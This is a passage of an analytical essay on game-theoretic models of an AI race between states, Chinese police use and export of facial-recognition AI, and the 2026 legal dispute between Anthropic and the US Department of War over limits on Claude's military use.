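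The evidence for the equations is also weak. Richardson tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth he found as support. But a military-industrial lobby in each country could produce the same growth, as could both countries reacting to a third. Later researchers found limited evidence of stable relationships of this kind. India and Pakistan looked like an exception between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The equations are best used to explain how mutual reaction can multiply a modest grievance, since they can't predict specific purchases such as how many drones China will buy.

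### Racing to the precipice

The arms in Richardson's model are expensive but do not harm the country that owns them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build a very powerful AI, and the winner's AI may cause a disaster for everyone, including the winner. The teams could be companies or countries.

Each team has an ability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so a slightly weaker team can get ahead by being more reckless. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 succeeds 70 per cent of the time and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival succeeds. Enmity runs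 from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Teams in this model cut their precautions until none can gain by cutting further. How much they cut depends partly on what they know about each other. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where ability is worth up to 2 points and skipping all precautions is worth 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
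|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity of 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity of 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity reduces the danger, since a team that can tolerate losing has less reason to gamble. More competitors increase the danger here, and so does more information. A team that knows it is strong can be careful and still expect to win, but if it also knows that a rival is close behind, it cuts precautions to stay in front. When teams know their abilities, the ablest team always wins anyway, so cutting precautions only makes the winner more likely to bring disaster on everyone.

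Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to two of these effects, though lower enmity never increased the risk in their model. If each team knows only its own ability and ability counts for much more than recklessness, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak and desperate team is less likely to beat more rivals. When enmity is low and ability counts for little, teams that know everything about each other can be safer than teams that know only about themselves.

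### What later models change

In the model, the team with the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced this rule with one in which a higher score only improves a state's chances of winning. They call the size of this improvement the "decisiveness" of the race. In their model, more decisive races were usually more dangerous, because each sacrifice of safety increased a state's chances of winning by more.

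Adding luck also changed the result about information. Two states that learn they are nearly level both cut corners, while two that learn they are far apart compete less. Openness about capabilities was more dangerous than secrecy only when the race was highly decisive, and it was safer in less decisive races.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials could not check the claim and believed they were behind, so they built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly demonstrated that the rivals were close, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases show that the mechanism is possible, but they are weak evidence that it is common, because the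 researchers chose them to fit the model. The American build-up is also better evidence of how many missiles were built than of whether engineers skimped on safety.

Nobody has measured how decisive an AI race would be. Competitors can copy one another within months, which suggests that small leads in today's military AI aren't very decisive. A race to an AI that improves itself could be far more so, and in that race, public rankings showing American and Chinese laboratories nearly level might do harm. Inspection could still be useful, because states in an assurance game badly need to know whether a rival is keeping a promise to hold back, which is different from knowing how capable it is.

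In another extension of the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome too, as they would if both states ran dangerous tests during the race. This made the race more dangerous, because a state that slowed down for safety protected both sides but reduced only its own chance of winning, so each took fewer precautions. This version may describe AI better than the original, since a laboratory in second place can also lose control of what it is testing.

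*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that choose whether to deploy a new technology now or wait until they know how to reduce its risks. If the rivalry is moderate or the trailing state is not very capable, that state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A capable state that trails a bitter enemy is more dangerous because it may gamble by cutting corners on safety. In that case, the shared risk can fall if it catches up. Trying to keep China slightly behind could therefore make a disaster more likely if relations are bad enough.

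Stafford and colleagues also warn that safer technology can lead states to take more risks. Suppose a government would refuse to deploy a system with a 20 per cent chance of disaster but would accept 15 per cent. If engineers reduce the risk to 15 per cent, the government deploys the system, and the actual chance of disaster rises from zero to 15 per cent. Past a certain point, further improvements make everyone safer, but safety research alone may not be enough if governments respond to every improvement by going faster.

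### States are not single players

All these models treat each state or team as having a single set of preferences. But in the United States, competing companies do much of the work on advanced AI. Capri argues that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other Silicon Valley firms drive much of the military race. If he is right, American AI could keep racing ahead even if the government decided to hold back, unless it also restrained the companies. Chinese planners would have to respond to what the companies built, even if the president had promised restraint.

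The interests of the people who make the decision may also differ from their country's. This is a particular problem for Katzke and Futerman, who count the concentration of power at home as a harm that comes with winning. It would harm most citizens, but a leader or company director who expected to hold that power might see it as the prize. Smaller conflicts of this kind are common in defence budgets, where a contractor profits from a programme even if the rival country cancels out its military value.

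Limiting the game to two players is easier to defend for superintelligence than for drones. Roussel and colleagues justify the limit for superintelligence by arguing that the necessary computing infrastructure and talent are immensely concentrated. Drones are much easier to make, as the war in Ukraine shows, and an agreement between the United States and China would not bind the other states and firms that produce them.

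The payoff tables also assume that holding back alone is a state's worst outcome. If mutual racing led to destruction and had a payoff below 0, racing would no longer be the best response to a rival that raced. A large enough shared danger could therefore stop some races, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes one in which the size of the disaster makes no difference, because a state that waits does not make the disaster less likely.

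## Does fear of a shared catastrophe stop a race?

If an uncontrolled AI could ruin everyone, including the country that built it, the United States and China would both have reason not to rush to deploy one. Three recent models differ on whether that would be enough to stop a race. David Tan, a finance researcher, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on a race that is already under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable. Roussel and colleagues go further and argue that such a danger could put a moratorium on superintelligence in each state's own interest. The models differ mainly over what happens to the danger when one state waits.

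### How the catastrophe cancels out

Tan imagines two states that could each deploy AGI. The first to do so pays the cost of deployment. If its AI is safe, it takes the whole prize and the other state gets nothing. If the AI is unsafe, both states suffer the same loss.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the AI is safe, that deploying it costs 1, and that a disaster would cost each state 40. A state that deploys first can expect 0.8 times the value of the prize, minus 8 for the risk of disaster (20 per cent of 40) and 1 for deployment. A state that waits while its rival deploys can expect minus 8. The state faces the same expected loss from disaster either way, so deploying is better than waiting whenever 0.8 times the prize is more than 1, or the prize is worth more than 1.25.

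But a state would gain on average by deploying only if the prize were worth more than 11.25, enough to cover the risk as well as the cost. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and 11.25 the "suicide region", where each state expects to lose by deploying but expects to lose more by letting its rival deploy. If the loss doubles to 80, the upper limit rises to 21.25 and the lower limit stays at 1.25. In this model, a bigger disaster deters no state and only widens the range of prizes for which states knowingly deploy at an expected loss.

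Even a state with no rival to fear would deploy earlier than is good for the world, because it would count only its own losses. A planner who cared about both states would count the loss of 40 for each state and wait for a prize of 21.25. Tan argues that nuclear deterrence works differently because under it a state that holds back can expect to survive.

A shorter version of the argument, published by the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, places the United States and China inside the suicide region today. According to it, both governments know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. The model cannot establish this, and Tan marks the present contest as a dot inside the region on a graph without estimating either the prize or the loss.

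### What if waiting makes a disaster less likely?

The loss cancels because the chance of disaster is 20 per cent whether a state deploys or waits. The extension below, which is not in Tan's paper, uses his payoffs but changes that chance to show how much the result depends on it.

Suppose that when one state waits, the chance of disaster falls from 20 to 15 per cent, perhaps because its rival feels less hurried and tests for longer. The expected loss from waiting is then 6 instead of 8, so deploying is better only if the prize is worth more than 3.75. If the disaster would cause a loss of 80, the prize must be worth more than 6.25, so the size of the disaster again affects the decision.

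| Chance of disaster if the state waits | Smallest prize worth deploying for, with a loss of 40 | With a loss of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 21% (the rival is more reckless) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 20% (waiting makes no difference) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 15% (the rival takes more care) | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 0% (the rival waits too) | 11.25 | 21.25 |

If the rival also waits, the smallest prize that makes deployment worthwhile equals the upper limit of the suicide region, so the region disappears. A state then deploys only when the gamble is worth taking on its own merits.

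The 21 per cent row illustrates what Tan calls the saviour's trap. A state that thinks its AI would be slightly safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, and that reason is stronger the worse the disaster would be, so the people most worried about a disaster may be the most eager to race. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all justified competing to build the most advanced AI partly by their distrust of whoever would otherwise build it.

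Tan's assumptions give some support to the 15 per cent row. In his model, the chance that an AI is safe rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. By his formula, a programme that took ten years to reach an 80 per cent chance of safety would need less than two more years to reach 85 per cent. But he compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy at the same moment, so nobody does the extra research in either case.

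The cancellation is also fragile when the loss is enormous, which is the case Tan cares about most. If the loss were 10,000 and waiting cut the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, the smallest prize worth deploying for would rise from 1.25 to 13.75. If waiting raised the chance by the same amount, a state would deploy even for no prize. With human extinction at stake, a government's decision would depend heavily on whether it thought its own deployment was more or less dangerous than its rival's.

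### Choosing before the race begins

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace of AI development and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. Coming first is worth more than coming second, and accelerating makes a country more likely to come first. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, which represents the danger of misuse, war or an AI nobody controls.

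In this example, coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. Two countries moving at the same pace each have a 50 per cent chance of coming first, but one that accelerates alone has a 75 per cent chance. Accelerating alone therefore gains a country 2, a quarter of the difference between 10 and 2. If the shared harm is 1, the gain exceeds it, so accelerating is worthwhile and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows one country's payoffs if the shared harm is 3.

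| | The rival keeps to the baseline | The rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **The country keeps to the baseline** | 6 | 1 |
| **The country accelerates** | 5 | 3 |

This is an assurance game. Each country prefers the baseline if its rival keeps to it, so mutual restraint is stable. The shared loss has to exceed only the 2 that a country can expect to gain by speeding up alone, not the whole advantage of coming first, which is 8 here.

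The right-hand column shows Tan's result. If the rival accelerates, the country suffers the shared loss whatever it does, so the loss cancels out and accelerating is better by 2, even if the shared loss were 3,000. Abraham and colleagues differ from Tan because they also consider a rival that might hold back. Tan explains the difference in much the same way, saying that they describe countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas he describes a race in which the rival's acceleration is already the default.

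Tan's suicide region also has the structure of an assurance game. In the earlier example, with a loss of 40 and a prize of 5, two states that both held back would neither gain nor lose anything. A state that deployed while its rival held back could expect to lose 5, so it would prefer to hold back too. If it thought its rival was about to deploy, it would deploy first, because it would expect to lose 5 by deploying and 8 by waiting. A greater danger widens the range of prizes for which states have these preferences, and so makes more agreements possible that neither side would want to break. Tan draws a bleaker conclusion from the same range because he assumes that no such agreement exists.

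*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns the point into a rule of thumb. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of disaster passes 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. These thresholds do not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the other side, although fear of losing dominates the political argument for racing. One reader raised the good objection that leaders may not weigh these outcomes as their citizens would. For example, an old ruler who hoped that superintelligence would cure ageing might accept a large risk to everyone else.

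Abraham and colleagues also model the race over many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. Until it does, both countries earn returns from ordinary progress. Restraint is easier to sustain if a steady pace brings better returns in the meantime, and this matters more the further away AGI is. But companies that move faster may well earn more along the way, and a distant catastrophe may not outweigh those regular profits. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and a country that accelerates alone earns an extra 0.5 per round until then. Under the paper's formula, restraint is then stable only if the shared cost exceeds 6.5, instead of 2.

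### Roussel's four worlds

Roussel and colleagues model a state that can either race, which carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which carries none. They measure the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The 15 per cent figure is an assumption informed by surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These answers show widespread worry among researchers, but they are opinions about a technology that nobody has built yet.

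The model produces four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause, whatever each expects the other to do. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to. In Preemption, both race. In Subversion, the leading state pauses while the trailing one keeps racing to try to overtake it. The formulas in the paper's appendix give the following boundaries for two evenly matched states.

| Harm, as a multiple of the value of winning | Loser gets nothing, low uncertainty | Loser gets nothing, moderate uncertainty | Loser gets 0.3, low uncertainty |
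|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 0.8 | Below 0.8 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 0.8 to 5.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 2.2 | Above 5.9 |

States race less readily if losing is more tolerable. Uncertainty also discourages racing, because a sprint may not decide who wins. Subversion occurs when one state has a clear lead. Fear restrains the leading state at a much lower level of harm than it restrains the trailing one. When the lead is slightly larger than the speed a rival could gain by racing, the leader pauses once the harm exceeds about 1.4, but the rival keeps racing until the harm reaches about 3.6.

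In this model, enough fear can stop a state from racing even if its rival is certain to race, because a state that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence is then safe. In the table's low-uncertainty cases, a pausing state has an 18 per cent chance of beating a racing rival, so pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to about 12. Because of this small reduction, the harm from a catastrophe does not cancel out when the state compares racing with pausing.

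It also depends on an unusual meaning of "pause". When both states pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence, but does so safely. This is closer to slow and careful development than to the moratorium the paper sets out to defend. If a pausing state could never win, the harm would cancel out just as it does for Tan, racing would always be the best response to racing, and Safe Harmony would disappear. Trust could survive, since each state might still prefer to pause if its rival did too.

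*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding existential risks that build up over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation, though cooperation is not automatic in any of these models.

### Would the rival race anyway?

The disagreement is therefore about how real governments behave. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any rival is certain to race, and they add that racing may convince an opponent that it must race too. In 2025, they saw no race to AGI yet. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many companies let anyone download their models.

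The Pentagon's latest request for AI data centres suggests that some of this evidence is out of date. But Chinese laboratories learn partly from American models, so a year without new American releases would probably slow them down too.

A laboratory that slows down does not necessarily take more care, and one that suddenly saw a chance to overtake the leader might take less. One side's pause could therefore reduce or increase the danger, and nobody has measured which is more likely. A pause is very unlikely to leave the danger unchanged, so Tan's exact cancellation is best treated as a limiting case. His saviour's trap is the more realistic warning, since neither government is likely to believe that the other would handle superintelligence more safely than it would.

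All three models let only the first AGI cause a catastrophe. If the loser's system could cause one too, joining the race would add a second source of risk, which gives one state's restraint another way to reduce the danger. In reply to a reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author accepts that mutual restraint could then become the only stable outcome at high levels of danger. Abraham and colleagues list a related extension, in which two countries accelerating is more dangerous than one. In the example above, a country would hold back even while its rival raced if joining in raised the expected cost by more than 2.

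### Deposits and shared prizes

Tan sees no hope in voluntary pauses and proposes changing the payoffs instead. Before deploying AGI, a state or company would place a large sum with an independent custodian. It would forfeit the money if it deployed without a safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Only the state that deploys would bear this cost, so it would not cancel out. In the example with a loss of 40, Tan's formula requires a deposit of 80 to make a state as cautious as the planner who cares about both sides. He calls this the double liability rule.

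The formula does not quite match the proposal, because in the formula a state loses its deposit only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20 per cent chance in the example. A state that was certain to forfeit the money for deploying without a certificate would need to deposit only 16 to have the same incentive. Even a fifth of the original deposit would be astronomical for a global catastrophe, though, and Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral for one. He expects deposits to be more useful against severe but survivable disasters, where the losses are finite, and points out that a smaller deposit would still discourage deployment somewhat.

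His other remedy is to share the prize. He borrows the idea of a windfall clause, a promise to redistribute the gains from advanced AI. If the loser were guaranteed half, neither state would have any reason to hurry. Smaller shares do much less. In the same example, giving the loser a quarter raises the smallest prize for which a state would deploy from 1.25 to 2.5, and giving it 40 per cent raises that figure to 6.25. The loser's share must be about 47 per cent to reach the planner's 21.25.

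Both remedies need someone to enforce them. Tan assumes that a regulatory authority exists, which is reasonable within a country because the US or Chinese government could demand deposits from its own companies. But no authority has that power over the two governments themselves. Neither would be likely to give a vast sum to a custodian that the other might influence, and losing a deposit would hardly deter a state that expected to dominate the world. Tan himself says that forfeiting the money could be "a rational price to pay for total strategic dominance".

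Sharing the prize has a similar weakness, because the winner would have to keep its promise after gaining the power to break it. The winner could divide profits but not military supremacy, which is the part of the prize that rivals fear most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that war becomes more plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others, and a windfall clause would depend on much the same promise.

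The Lowy Institute version of the argument relies on "a fundamental restructuring of the game itself" rather than on trust. But the same two governments would have to agree to the new rules and then obey them, so they would still need to trust each other when they negotiated the treaty.

Two rival powers might be able to enforce an agreement on each other without any higher authority. Abraham and colleagues examine a strategy in which both countries keep to a baseline pace of development until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The threat of retaliation works if each can detect cheating and AGI is unlikely to arrive before the retaliation begins. A country that expected to win in the next round would have little to fear from retaliation afterwards.

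Inspection could also destabilise a race near its end. Tan expects it to calm both states while AGI is far off, because each can see that the other is not about to deploy. If inspectors later reported that one state was close, its rival might rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. He would therefore combine inspection with a shared prize, which brings back the problem that the winner no longer needs to share.

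### Would a smaller disaster change anything?

Some people hope that a limited disaster will frighten governments into cooperating before a greater one occurs. Tan's examples of such a "warning shot" include a trading program that sets off a worldwide financial collapse, a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the grid, and terrorists who use freely available AI models to make a new pathogen. He expects none of these to stop a race by itself. In his model, a warning only leads states to believe that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, and the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the decision to race. If each state thinks its own AI is safer, the warning makes them all hurry. He allows one exception, a disaster severe enough to make governments adopt deposits or prize-sharing.

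A disaster could also persuade people that AI is more likely to fail. Even in Tan's model this has a small effect. If the chance that the AI is safe falls from 80 to 50 per cent, the smallest prize worth deploying it for rises from 1.25 to 2. Abraham and colleagues also mention the possibility that minor accidents cause a public backlash, which stalls development and reduces the advantage of coming first. A government would have less reason to rush to build a dangerous system if it knew its voters would not let it use one.

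A warning could also turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In the earlier example, this happens if governments raise their estimate of the shared harm from 1 to 3. Both would then prefer mutual restraint, but each would still race if it expected the other to, so the warning would make an agreement possible without bringing one about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar fictional case. After the world shuts down a dangerous AI system and deletes every copy, the United States and China both see that worse is coming. Each still worries that the other will race ahead, so they agree to limit the size of new training runs.

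History gives some support to the hopeful view. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that major changes in global institutions require a crisis, and points out that the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second. But these wars were two of the worst disasters in history, and the League did not prevent the second. The same paper cites climate change as a warning, since action remains difficult despite a fairly clear scientific consensus. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats it as an open question which kinds of warning lead to effective change. It also asks whether researchers could stage convincing demonstrations under controlled conditions, which would be a much safer way to learn than waiting for an accident.

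Alarm has sometimes changed policy without a disaster. Roussel and colleagues list an open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, President Biden's order on AI safety that October, and a declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park in November. In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of safety institutes. Roussel and colleagues take this as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control, and that a moratorium may be closer than most people assume. But none of these measures stopped either country from building more powerful systems, and Trump has since cancelled Biden's order. Governments can evidently be alarmed about AI and keep racing, perhaps because each still expects the other to go ahead.

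## What does competition in surveillance AI cost the states that build it?

Governments use surveillance AI to spy on rivals and to watch their own populations, and companies sell it to governments abroad. Only the spying is plainly a contest between rivals. The best evidence on domestic surveillance comes from China, where police buy more surveillance AI after local protests. But those purchases also strengthen the companies through which China competes abroad.

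### From a street camera to a police visit

In August 2018 a municipal police department in the north-eastern Chinese province of Heilongjiang ordered a facial recognition system that would cover at least 30 million people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) counts 28,023 such contracts between Chinese security agencies and facial recognition companies.

In a typical facial recognition system, a camera records a crowd, and software finds each face and turns it into a list of numbers describing its features. The software compares that list with others made from identity photographs and returns the closest matches. An officer decides whether a match is good enough to act on. Police may then question the person or follow them through other cameras.

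Older cameras recorded the same scenes, but somebody had to watch the footage. Facial recognition lets police start with a name and find out where that person has been, and with whom. Software that transcribes and translates phone calls makes conversations searchable in much the same way. But false matches increase with the size of the database. If the software wrongly matched one stranger in a million, checking one face against 30 million people would produce about 30 wrong names.

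Governments also exaggerate what their systems can do. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) notes that Chinese police wore smart glasses that could identify people only if they stood still for several seconds. Billboards that shamed jaywalkers relied on staff who sorted the photographs by hand. The technology has since improved, but even a poor system may keep people away from a protest if they believe it can recognise them.

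### What protests did to police purchases

Beraja and colleagues used news coverage to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020, which they classed as protests, demands or threats. Using a database of nearly three million government contracts, they compared unrest in each prefecture (an administrative area below the province) with what its police bought in the following quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

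A booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so the researchers also used the weather. Thunder, for example, helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest on days when other parts of China did. Unrest attributed to such weather also led to more purchases, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations in the main results. That figure depends partly on a random step in the calculation, and the median across 100 repetitions was 0.24. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

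Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison of prefectures could make AI look like a cause of protest. To test whether the purchases worked, Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much unrest rose in weather that usually brings it. The rise was about a quarter smaller where police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half as large where they had more of both AI and cameras. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which suggests that people were not simply reacting to the sight of more equipment.

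This evidence is good but not conclusive. Although the weather was random, which prefectures bought AI was not, and the estimates are fairly imprecise. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not have the same effect, which makes it less likely that well-run local governments explain the result. The researchers do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, and their data end before today's language models.

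The companies that won these contracts gained too. Within two years of a first police contract that followed local unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of nearly 49 per cent. Many were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers suggest that access to police data partly explains these gains, because companies can use it to train other products. But their count of new products is little guide to whether any was a major advance.

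The Chinese state therefore gets fewer protests and a stronger industry, while its citizens lose some of their ability to object. Citizens may also benefit if the cameras help catch criminals, but the study does not measure that. Some scholars think the central government uses reports of local unrest to learn what local officials would rather hide. If they are right, suppressing protests also deprives Beijing of information.

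States that build large databases also risk having a rival steal them, and the more data they hold on their population, the more they can lose in a single break-in. In 2015 the United States disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be working for China, had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. In 2022 someone offered to sell what they claimed were Shanghai police records on a billion people.

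### Selling surveillance abroad

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international surveillance AI deals between 2008 and 2021, of which China accounted for 250 and the United States for 215. American sales went mostly to established democracies, whereas Chinese sales were split almost evenly between those and other countries. Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to an established democracy, a bias that American exports did not show.

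Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest increased the chance of a purchase that year by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. The researchers found no similar pattern in established democracies or in purchases from the United States. American companies may not disclose sales to repressive governments, but the results barely changed when the researchers excluded the United States from the comparison between China and other exporters.

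The effect of the exports on the countries that buy them is less clear. The quality of elections fell in autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues think a government's decision to tighten control may explain both the purchases and the decline. Of 21 such countries that bought a lot during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 that bought little. With so few countries, the gap could easily be due to chance. Elections also got worse where such governments bought American systems during unrest, although that result is noisier. Only 3 of the 23 American companies in the data had published a policy against such sales.

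None of this shows that Chinese companies export in response to American ones. They may just be selling a product that their own police helped them develop. But the sales give Washington a reason to see Chinese technology as a threat to democracy, which can intensify the wider rivalry even if the companies' only motive is profit.

### Does rivalry push democracies the same way?

Many critics of the race fear that democracies will adopt the surveillance they condemn to keep up with a less scrupulous rival. A dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of War partly tests this fear. The department had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In January 2026, the department asked for permission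 to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic was still willing to take part in the rivalry. Its statement supports chip export controls "to ensure a democratic advantage", and the longer text in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* also accepts lawful foreign intelligence work. DW reported that Amodei, the chief executive, called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He also argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to control deadly weapons without a human in charge.

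The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a supplier setting the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends that position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that the armed forces face serious uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. There is also a democratic case for the department's position, since voters can't remove a chief executive the way they can a president.

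Surveillance can be "lawful" and still be extensive. American agencies have bought people's location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. AI could combine many such purchases into a detailed picture of millions of lives, even if each purchase was legal. Congress could forbid this for every supplier, which would protect people better than a clause in one company's contract. Until it does, the contract may restrict agencies more than the law does.

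The government did much more than cancel the contract. Scientific American reported that a senior official had told Axios that Anthropic would "pay a price". On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both rulings can stand.

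| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person", even without hostile intent |
| Was the government punishing Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No, it was reacting to the refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Blocks the broader restrictions | Lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its systems and contracts |

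In 2026, a federal judge ruled against the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. She described the government's record as "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026) and found "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

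The appeals court gave more weight to what might go wrong in an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence included Claude's refusals when researchers at one agency put questions to it, and a statement by Anthropic that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic maintains that it never objected to particular operations. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission, and two of the three judges thought this fear was reasonable. The third thought the law required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after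 delivery.

The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed several earlier panel rulings that favoured the executive.

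The dispute shows a government using its buying power against a company that insisted on limits. It does not show that the Pentagon planned to watch Americans, or that competition with China caused its demand. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Refusing has been expensive but bearable so far. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports. A smaller supplier might not be able to take that risk.

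### When watching a rival makes both safer

Surveillance can also improve security by exposing spies and stopping attacks, though outsiders can seldom check how often it does. *Global AI Ethics* notes that the American government exaggerated how many terrorist attacks the National Security Agency's programmes had prevented.

Watching a rival's weapons has a better record. In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal to let each country photograph the other from the air, and in 1960 it shot down an American spy plane, which wrecked a summit in Paris. Satellites then made such photographs routine, and the images helped disprove Khrushchev's boast about missile production. President Johnson said in 1967 that the United States had been building things it didn't need because its guesses were so far off. In their 1972 arms control agreements, the two governments promised not to interfere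 with each other's means of checking compliance, which included satellites.

AI could help in the same way by sorting satellite images faster and spotting new bases or data centres. But the Cold War agreements limited things that a satellite could count, and a photograph of a data centre does not show what software it runs. Better tracking could also frighten a rival if it exposed the missiles and submarines the rival's deterrent depends on.

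The reasons for monitoring a rival's weapons do not justify monitoring one's own citizens, because counting missile silos does not require a database of faces. Domestic surveillance may even leave rivals knowing less about each other, because facial recognition cameras across a city make it harder for foreign intelligence officers to meet sources there. Satellites can show what a government has built, but human sources are often the best way to learn what it intends.

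## Could AI make a nuclear first strike look worthwhile?

The satellites and software that help a government count a rival's missiles could also help it destroy them. In a disarming first strike, one state tries to destroy another's nuclear weapons before they can be fired. None of the three great powers could attempt this today without expecting devastating retaliation. If AI changed that, one government might believe it could win a nuclear war, and its rival would have to prepare for an attack.

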